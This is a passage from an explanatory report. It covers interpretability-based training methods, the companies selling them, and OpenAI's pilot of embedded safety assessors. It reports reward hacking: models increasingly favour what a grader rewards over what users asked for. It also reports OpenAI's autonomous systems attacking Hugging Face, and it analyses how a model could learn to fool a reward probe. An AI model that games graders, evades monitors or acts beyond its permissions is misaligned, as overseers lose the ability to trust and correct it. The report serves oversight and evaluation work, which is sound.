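A service has to apply run-time steering to every answer, whereas training changes the weights once. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, so it gives no direct signal against a fault that the examples don't contain, such as a stray Chinese word that appears in fewer than 1% of the model's replies.

The Qwen team added that signal to the training loss. They first found features that were much more active on Chinese than on other languages, then penalised high scores for those features on text in any other language:

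loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of max(0, s − average s)

Here s is a Chinese feature's score at one token, and the average is the feature's usual score in that token's language. If the average for Spanish text is −1, a score of 0.5 on a Spanish token adds 1.5 to the sum and a score of −2 adds nothing.

| Training on 210,000 examples | Qwen3-1.7B: switches to Chinese / Russian / Korean | Qwen3-8B: switches to Chinese / Russian / Korean |
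|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81 / 0.19 / 0.36 | 0.96 / 0.16 / 0.43 |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 0.66 / 0.11 / 0.34 | 0.70 / 0.09 / 0.22 |
| With a different penalty | 0.53 / 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.70 / 0.12 / 0.23 |
| With the feature loss | 0.22 / 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.07 / 0.07 |

(Percentage of answers that switched unexpectedly.)

In the small model, answers with unwanted Chinese fell from 81 in 10,000 to 22. In the larger model, the feature loss was only slightly better than the alternatives at preventing unwanted Chinese. The team's claim that general abilities stayed the same or improved is slightly overstated. In the 8B model trained on a smaller dataset, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and 2.9 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but rose by 2.4 on a coding test.

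Penalising a feature is risky if it also has a legitimate use. The Qwen team found features whose activation rose sharply when a model got stuck in endless repetition, but the same features were active when it repeated a question on request. The team therefore used the features to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning instead of penalising them. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The team steered one answer in each group towards repetition, which gave the model a regular example of what to avoid.

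In all three models tested, this method reduced endless repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts much faster and further than ordinary reinforcement learning did. An earlier attempt to steer towards good answers had failed because steering could not supply correct reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent. Poor fluency matters much less in an example the model is learning to avoid.

The team also used features to create safety training data. A language model wrote requests from the descriptions of safety-related features, and the software kept only those that activated the intended feature. Training on 4,000 of these examples and 4,000 real ones gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 real examples. The gain came entirely from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which fell from 34.5% to 20.5%. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 22% to 24%.

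### Persona vectors

Training can also change a model's character in unintended ways. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering directions for traits such as flattery that software can compute from a description of the trait alone. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the procedure to 240 traits. For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answered questions with both kinds of prompt, and a judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. If the scores for the two sets of answers differed enough, the trait's vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on each set.

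*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using the vector at run time to monitor a trait or subtracting it to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. Chen and colleagues also proposed using the vectors to flag training data likely to change a trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* supports the general idea. Goodfire used probes to identify preference data that had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests, and removing that data before retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

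Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies some of the trait, training puts less pressure on the weights to learn it. Suppose the training answers push the model towards a reading of 4 along a flattery direction. If the added vector supplies 3, the weights need to learn only 1, which remains after the vector is removed.

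A system prompt used during training can also keep a model from picking up a trait in its training data. In a toy experiment, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capitals, with a system prompt saying that it always spoke Spanish. Without that prompt, the trained model wrote in English but still in capitals.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting in nine setups, each with one trait to keep and one to suppress. On average, neither was clearly better, and both did better than two other established methods. In three setups, a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait, such as hate speech in a safety-trained model. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these setups, while preventative steering worked well in two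 of them. Models trained with inoculation prompts also sometimes showed the unwanted trait again when a later prompt resembled the training one.

Riché and colleagues' own method, which replaces the vector with a small set of temporary weights, gave a better balance on average, but the confidence intervals were wide and the ranking varied considerably between setups.

### Probes as a source of reward

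Goodfire advertises that it cut a language model's hallucinations by 58%, at about a ninetieth of the cost of using a judge model. Both figures depend heavily on what they include.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to check factual claims in Gemma 3 12B's answers, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the results. One probe locates claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the software prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and these grades provide most of the signal for reinforcement learning.

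The 58% reduction is for the whole system, in which the probes keep running after training. For each flagged claim, the system generates 32 responses and inserts the best one into the text. About 35 of the 58 percentage points came from the effect of these insertions on the rest of the answer, and 13 from fixing the claims themselves. The other 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims, so running only the new weights would give a 10% reduction. The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitor and inserted responses.

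Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. A cheaper judge than Gemini would narrow the gap. They tried having Gemma grade its own corrections, but when choosing among 256 responses, its success rate was nearly 15 points lower than that of the probes. Anyone repeating the work would also have to pay for the Gemini labels used to train the probes.

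The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it did not reduce errors by saying less. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so any systematic mistake it made would affect both. The researchers checked its labels by hand to limit this risk.

### Learning to evade the detector

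A model that gets its reward from a probe might learn to fool the probe instead of improving. It could change its activations so that the probe no longer detects false claims, or write text that the probe misreads.

Prasad and colleagues guarded against the first possibility by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the trained model's text, so changes to the trained model's own activations cannot raise its reward. To limit the second possibility, they also rewarded text that was clear and on topic. They argue that, under these conditions, learning the behaviour is easier for the model than evading the probe.

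The results support this for the roughly 360 steps of training that Prasad and colleagues ran. Both Gemini's grades and the probes' scores improved. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. In *Features as Rewards*, its announcement of the work, Goodfire takes this as a sign that training need not ruin a probe for monitoring. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training could change the result, so a developer who trains for longer should keep checking a sample of claims by some means other than the probes.

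The Qwen language loss does not use a frozen copy, because it trains the model to lower the feature's own score. The drop in stray Chinese shows that the output changed. But the feature may no longer reliably detect Chinese in the trained model, so a developer should test it again before using it as a monitor.

### Tracing behaviour to preference data

Prasad and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted to change, whereas other Goodfire researchers examined training data to predict behavioural changes that nobody had thought to look for. They used Dolci, a preference dataset from the research institute Ai2, which develops the open Olmo models. Each of its roughly 260,000 examples contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the chosen answers.

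In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran both answers through the model before this training and recorded which SAE features were more active on the chosen one. They grouped related features and looked for the kinds of example where the difference was largest. They predicted that training would strengthen the features that were more active on the chosen answers.

Across the dataset, these predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed, while predictions about particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%. The researchers measured the changes with SAE features and tested the predictions on Dolci prompts, so behaviour on very different prompts may be less predictable.

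Training on Dolci improved general ability but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces this partly to examples that present the request as fiction, where the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. Ai2 had published both these examples and the checkpoints from before and after the training, so the researchers could change one part of the process and compare the result with the official models, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

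They tried several repairs, including removing examples and steering during training. The most successful was reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted concept:

new reward = reward − λ × concept score

Reward shaping subtracts λ times an answer's score for harmful compliance from its reward. Suppose an answer that complies with a harmful request has a reward of 3 and a score of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 2 and a score of 0. With λ = 1, the rewards become 1 and 2, so training favours the refusal. A larger λ strengthens this effect, whereas removing the example can only stop the model from learning from it. Across Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only repair that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

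Steering during training worked less well. When the researchers steered the chosen answers towards refusal, the refusal vector had less effect on the trained model, which suggests that the weights had partly adapted to counter it. The problem was smaller when they steered the rejected answers instead.

Narrower behaviours were harder to remove. Training had also taught a Llama model to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, invent web links on sensitive topics, recognise benchmark questions, and write fan fiction in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond. The best repair reduced all four behaviours on average, but only the partial reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Removing the fan fiction examples was not enough to stop the model from writing such stories, perhaps because an earlier stage of training had used many more of them.

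The post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a similar problem in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. Many behaviours came back after filtering, even when the model trained only on code or reasoning examples. Refusal was the main exception, so success in repairing refusals is a poor guide to other behaviours.

The same study gives one reason to use a dictionary instead of probes. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop models from picking up individual formatting habits, such as bold text or emoji. Methods aimed at one habit generally reduced the others too. SAE features were more selective but removed less of the formatting overall.

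### Models built around concepts

All these methods look for concepts in a model that training did not organise around them. Guide Labs, an interpretability company, instead trains models with named concepts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer just before the final matrix that scores the possible next tokens. The layer's output is a sum, so each token's score is one too:

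token score = term for concept 1 + term for concept 2 + … + remainder

If the concept "civil engineering" contributes 2 to the score for "bridge", removing it lowers that score by exactly 2. With an SAE, this calculation is approximate, because its dictionary doesn't fully reconstruct the activation and later layers transform any change the user makes.

A concept's label can be wrong even though the sum is exact. Guide Labs built a library of over 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents and used software to label more than a trillion tokens with them, so labelling mistakes can carry over into the concepts. The remainder holds whatever the named concepts miss, so there is no named concept for controlling a behaviour outside the library. An edit can also affect later text less predictably, because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next ones.

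Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison mixes the effect of the concept layer with that of less training. To separate the two, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with the layer performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. The layer makes up 4% of the 8B model's parameters. The main practical drawback is that a developer has to train such a model from scratch or use one that already exists.

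### Choosing a method

| Task | Access needed | Method to try | Side effect to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change tone, topic or format | Text only | Written instruction | Effect on accuracy |
| Stop a rare fault that instructions don't prevent | Weights | Steering with a gate | False alarms, and quality when the gate opens |
| Remove that fault permanently | Weights and training | Feature loss, or steered bad examples if the feature has normal uses | General ability, and whether the feature still detects the fault |
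| Teach a skill from data that also shows a bad trait | Weights and training data | Inoculation prompt, or preventative steering if no prompt brings out the trait | Loss of the skill, and return of the trait under similar prompts |
| Improve something too expensive to grade each time | Weights, training and some reliable labels | Probe rewards on a frozen copy | Evasion of the probe |
| Find what preference data will teach | The data, the model before training, and a dictionary | Comparison of features in chosen and rejected answers | Behaviours that survive the repair |
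| Trace and edit named concepts exactly | A model built for this purpose | Concept layer | Lower general ability, and gaps in the concept library |

Access to a model's weights also lets other people weaken the refusals its developer trained into it. A developer who can tolerate few side effects should start with an instruction, then try gated steering if that fails, because both are easy to withdraw. Training makes more sense when the fault appears often enough to measure before and after, and the developer has tests for the abilities that training might damage. Ungated steering is a poor choice for any of these tasks if even a small loss of fluency or accuracy would be unacceptable.

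## Who builds the tools and how to weigh their claims

Much of the evidence about features and steering comes from organisations that stand to gain from it. Goodfire and Guide Labs sell interpretability, while Google and Alibaba release dictionaries for models they want people to use. Goodfire now examines models at OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it. The results may well be right, but these interests can affect which results a company publishes and what it compares them with.

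### Goodfire's change of product

Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and others founded Goodfire in 2024 and financed it with venture capital. Its first product, Ember, was a hosted service that let developers search a Llama model's SAE features and change their values. In November 2024, Goodfire argued that steering could be far more powerful than prompting or fine-tuning. A company with ten kinds of customer, for example, could adjust a few features for each kind instead of maintaining ten prompts. Goodfire called this "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning", but conceded that steering can't give a model new knowledge.

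The only measurement in that sales case was a chart of how answer length changed as developers steered more strongly towards conciseness. Conciseness turned out to be a favourable example. When Sprejer and colleagues later tested Auto Steer, steering towards conciseness reduced the smaller Llama model's accuracy by far less than the average for the behaviours they tested.

Goodfire has raised at least $200 million in two rounds. Menlo Ventures led the $50 million round in 2025, and Anthropic was among the investors, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability research "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. B Capital led the $150 million round in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding,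 Learning From, and Designing AI*. Goodfire's partial list of investors in that round did not include Anthropic.

The second announcement also described a different business. In 2024 Goodfire had addressed any engineer tired of rewriting prompts. By 2026 it wanted a few partners building "high-stakes or frontier systems", and it named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft. Much of this work concerns scientific models. The Arc Institute used Goodfire's tools on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and Goodfire studied another biological model for the company Prima Mente.

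In April 2026 Goodfire introduced Silico, its current product. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model, returns the results and learns over time. The customer's team gets a shared workspace for training and debugging. Goodfire advertises Silico for every type of AI model and says it can find spurious correlations, diagnose training faults, change behaviour and get more from less data. Goodfire lists no price, and customers have to request access.

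Silico automates the steps that agents found hardest in independent tests. In both SAEScientist-Bench and AuditBench, agents often had good evidence but misread it or failed to follow it up. Goodfire's agent may be better, since the company can give it more tools and time. But a customer who receives only the agent's conclusions couldn't notice such mistakes.

### Why the steering service closed

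In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its 2024 sales pitch saying it had deprecated its "SAE demo interface and API". The notice doesn't name Ember, and Goodfire gave no reason for the deprecation.

Weak demand is one explanation. Prompting takes almost no effort to try and usually worked better. In 2024, Goodfire had noticed that its customers preferred to change prompts and move to newer models quickly rather than invest in fine-tuning. It presented this as an argument for steering, which is as quick to change as a prompt. But customers can keep a prompt when they move to a newer model, whereas a dictionary fits only the model it was trained on. Goodfire had released dictionaries for just two Llama models, so its customers would have had to stay with those models or wait for new dictionaries.

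A company may also close a product that people like because another one pays better. The notice appeared in the same month as the $150 million round, when Goodfire was looking for a few large partners. A public API for two ageing models would have done little for those partners. Goodfire's research was also changing, and in November its researchers argued for reading neurons directly, which needs no SAE.

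Usage or revenue figures would help distinguish these explanations. Without them, the closure is moderate evidence that steering does not sell well as a general tool for developers. It is much weaker evidence about steering inside a larger service, because Silico still offers to change a model's behaviour.

### OpenAI's approach

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A price above $5 billion would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation.

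The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks with Goodfire about either an acquisition or a partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire and argues that neurons are much easier to read than the field had believed. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the report, Goodfire turned down the purchase because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. This account relies on news reporting, and the talks may not have reached a formal offer.

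The price is poor evidence that Goodfire's methods work. A company that has just lost control of its own agents may pay a great deal for a team of specialists, even if it is unsure about their latest theory. Cammarata's claims still depend on experiments, and nobody has yet run the ones that would distinguish his account from superposition.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the descriptions of their work.

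| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Embedded researchers, who use Goodfire's own platform on the models' internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |
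| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts | A report on released models only |

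Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides every request for more access. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

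The weakest of these terms concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one but may not publish anything about it, although the committee will receive the full findings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before outsiders usually test a model. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, the public would have to rely on OpenAI or the committee to disclose it.

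Apollo's terms deal with unwelcome findings more directly. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this on the engineer's word alone, but it could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If that failed, it could report that OpenAI would not confirm something relevant.

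### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also screens individual Transluce staff for conflicts of interest, so the company under assessment has a say in who assesses it. Screening individuals would do little about Goodfire's most important conflicts, which involve the company as a whole. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has invested in Goodfire, and OpenAI has considered buying it and might do so again. The assessment also uses Goodfire's own platform, so a successful result would help Goodfire sell the platform to other developers.

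An investor's rivalry might bias the findings towards harshness, while the hope of a contract or a sale would bias them towards leniency. Mowshowitz treats Goodfire's reported refusal to sell as a sign of its motives, but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The comparison seems right, since the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers, and the work is better described as technical help than as an independent audit. It may still make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more directly than a public report would.

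Evaluators can depend on a developer for access as well as money. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no money from OpenAI but needs its cooperation for the broader assessment it hopes to carry out in early 2027 as a follow-up to the pilot. Apollo had worked with OpenAI several times before, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Some of that work produced unflattering results, and one joint project found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users had asked for. This record offers some reassurance that evaluators can report bad results while maintaining a relationship with the developer.

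### Criticism of the access

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several safety researchers objected that the pilot falls well short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive, which would probably make employees hesitate to bring it safety complaints.

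Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, also criticised the pilot. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety staff that autumn. He wrote that embedded auditing fails if auditors are "hired to do a specific job", and that OpenAI was quietly abandoning its promise. He has an obvious grievance, but he also knows what the earlier investigators needed.

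OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for the claims being assessed.

The critics are right on the narrow point that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot also fails the standard of Apollo Research, a participant, which argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. The limits may already be hampering the testing. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale's researchers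 warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

Limited access makes it hard to interpret an assessment that finds no problems. Evidence that a model undermines its safeguards is valid even if Apollo had little access, but when Apollo finds nothing, readers need to know where it was allowed to look. The assessors' right to describe the limits on their access is therefore the most valuable part of the agreements.

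### The other suppliers

Guide Labs, also a company, sells models rather than tools for examining other people's models. Its Steerling-8B has a layer of named concepts built in. Guide Labs' business depends on showing that such a layer reduces a model's ability only slightly, and its own researchers ran the experiments that found a small and stable reduction. Because each model must be trained with the layer from the start, an outside group would need a large budget to repeat the comparison.

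Google and Alibaba release their dictionaries for free, but they benefit when researchers use them. Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope draw researchers to Gemma and Qwen models, where they may find faults that the companies can then fix. Neither company needs to sell steering, which may be why Google's team could publish a finding that probes built on its SAE features did worse than plain linear probes. Findings like this, which count against the publisher's own tools, deserve more trust than favorable ones.

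Neuronpedia hosts features from many suppliers, so it has less reason than Goodfire or Google to favour one method, but it depends on laboratories for its dictionaries and natural language autoencoders. Louapre used Neuronpedia's labels to choose the Eiffel Tower feature, and some of the expert features in SAEScientist-Bench came from its public examples. An error in its labels could therefore affect several studies that appear independent.

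Transluce is a US tax-exempt charity, or 501(c)(3). It publishes research and builds tools, including Docent, which helps people analyse the behaviour of AI agents. It has published an independence policy and plans to report the conditions of its OpenAI work under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A nonprofit has no shareholders to please, but it still has funders and needs access, so the terms of its work deserve the same scrutiny as a company's.

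Anthropic's position is less visible because it has several roles. It invested in Goodfire, published the method behind natural language autoencoders, and ran the fellowship in which Shone and Dunlap wrote their posts on neurons. Those posts appeared in the same month as Goodfire's paper on neurons and broadly agree with it. Shone and Dunlap ran their own experiments, so the agreement is some evidence for Goodfire's findings, but it would be stronger evidence from a group with no financial connection to Goodfire. inneratom-ai came closer to such an independent check when it repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 models, and its results were less favourable.

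### Sorting the claims

A vendor's claim can rest on a product page, a company paper, code or weights that outsiders can examine, or an independent test. Released weights let others check a claim but don't confirm it, and an independent test may contradict it.

| Claim | Strongest kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Silico can diagnose and improve every type of AI model (Goodfire) | Product page | A description of the product, with no measurements |
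| Studying a biological model revealed a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers (Goodfire) | Company announcement | A lead for medical research that still needs testing on new patients |
| Interpretability-based training halved hallucinations (Goodfire) | Company paper | A 58% reduction for a whole system, but only 10% from the trained weights alone |
| A concept layer gives exact control at a small cost (Guide Labs) | Company paper | Exact sums for each token's score; the labels can still be wrong |
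| A feature-based loss prevents stray Chinese (Alibaba) | Company paper, with released dictionaries | A large gain in the small model and a slight one in the larger |
| A small share of neurons does most of the work (Goodfire) | Independent test of one result | True in Goodfire's model; Gemma 3 models needed about three to five times the share |
| Steering is more powerful than prompting (Goodfire) | Independent tests | Often a stronger effect on behaviour from Auto Steer, but much lower accuracy |

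Companies can state a result more strongly in an announcement than in the paper, as Goodfire did with its hallucination result. When it announced its second funding round, it wrote that it had used interpretability to train a model to hallucinate half as often. In the paper, most of that reduction depends on probes and inserted corrections that keep running after training, so a customer who installed only the new weights would get a fraction of the advertised reduction.

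The Alzheimer's claim, which Goodfire calls the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, needs a different kind of check. A model may use a pattern because it reflects the disease, or because the samples from patients and healthy people differed in some other way, such as age or the laboratory that processed them. Researchers can use interpretability to identify the pattern and suggest which explanation is right, but only data from other patients, collected elsewhere, can confirm that doctors could use the pattern.

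Outsiders could test Auto Steer when its API was open to anyone. The API is now gone, so nobody can repeat those tests, although Goodfire's two released dictionaries still allow experiments on the same features. Silico is harder to test because outside researchers need access from Goodfire. The company's move from a public service to private partnerships has made its product claims harder to check, even as its researchers publish more detailed papers.

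### Questions for buyers and regulators

A company considering one of these tools could ask the vendor:

1. How does the tool compare with a written instruction and a linear probe on our own model, using examples the vendor has not seen? Google's probe comparison and most of the steering tests suggest that the simpler method may win.
2. Which part of the system produces the improvement, and what has to keep running after installation? The answer determines both the benefit and the cost.
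3. Can we see every experiment the agent ran, including those it discarded? A summary may conceal a misread measurement.
4. If we change models or the vendor closes the product, what do we keep? Probes and steering directions would stop working on a new model, and without the training data the buyer could not rebuild them.
5. May we publish our own test results, including bad ones?

A regulator who relies on an outside assessment needs to ask about the assessor and the developer as well:

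1. Who pays the assessor, who owns it, and has the developer discussed buying it or hiring its staff?
2. Which requests for access did the developer refuse, and which models did it exclude from the published report?
3. Who can remove material from the report, on what grounds, and does anyone independent of the developer's management receive the full version?
4. How often did the assessor's tools miss planted flaws in models similar to this one? Without that figure, a report that found nothing can't show how much risk remains.
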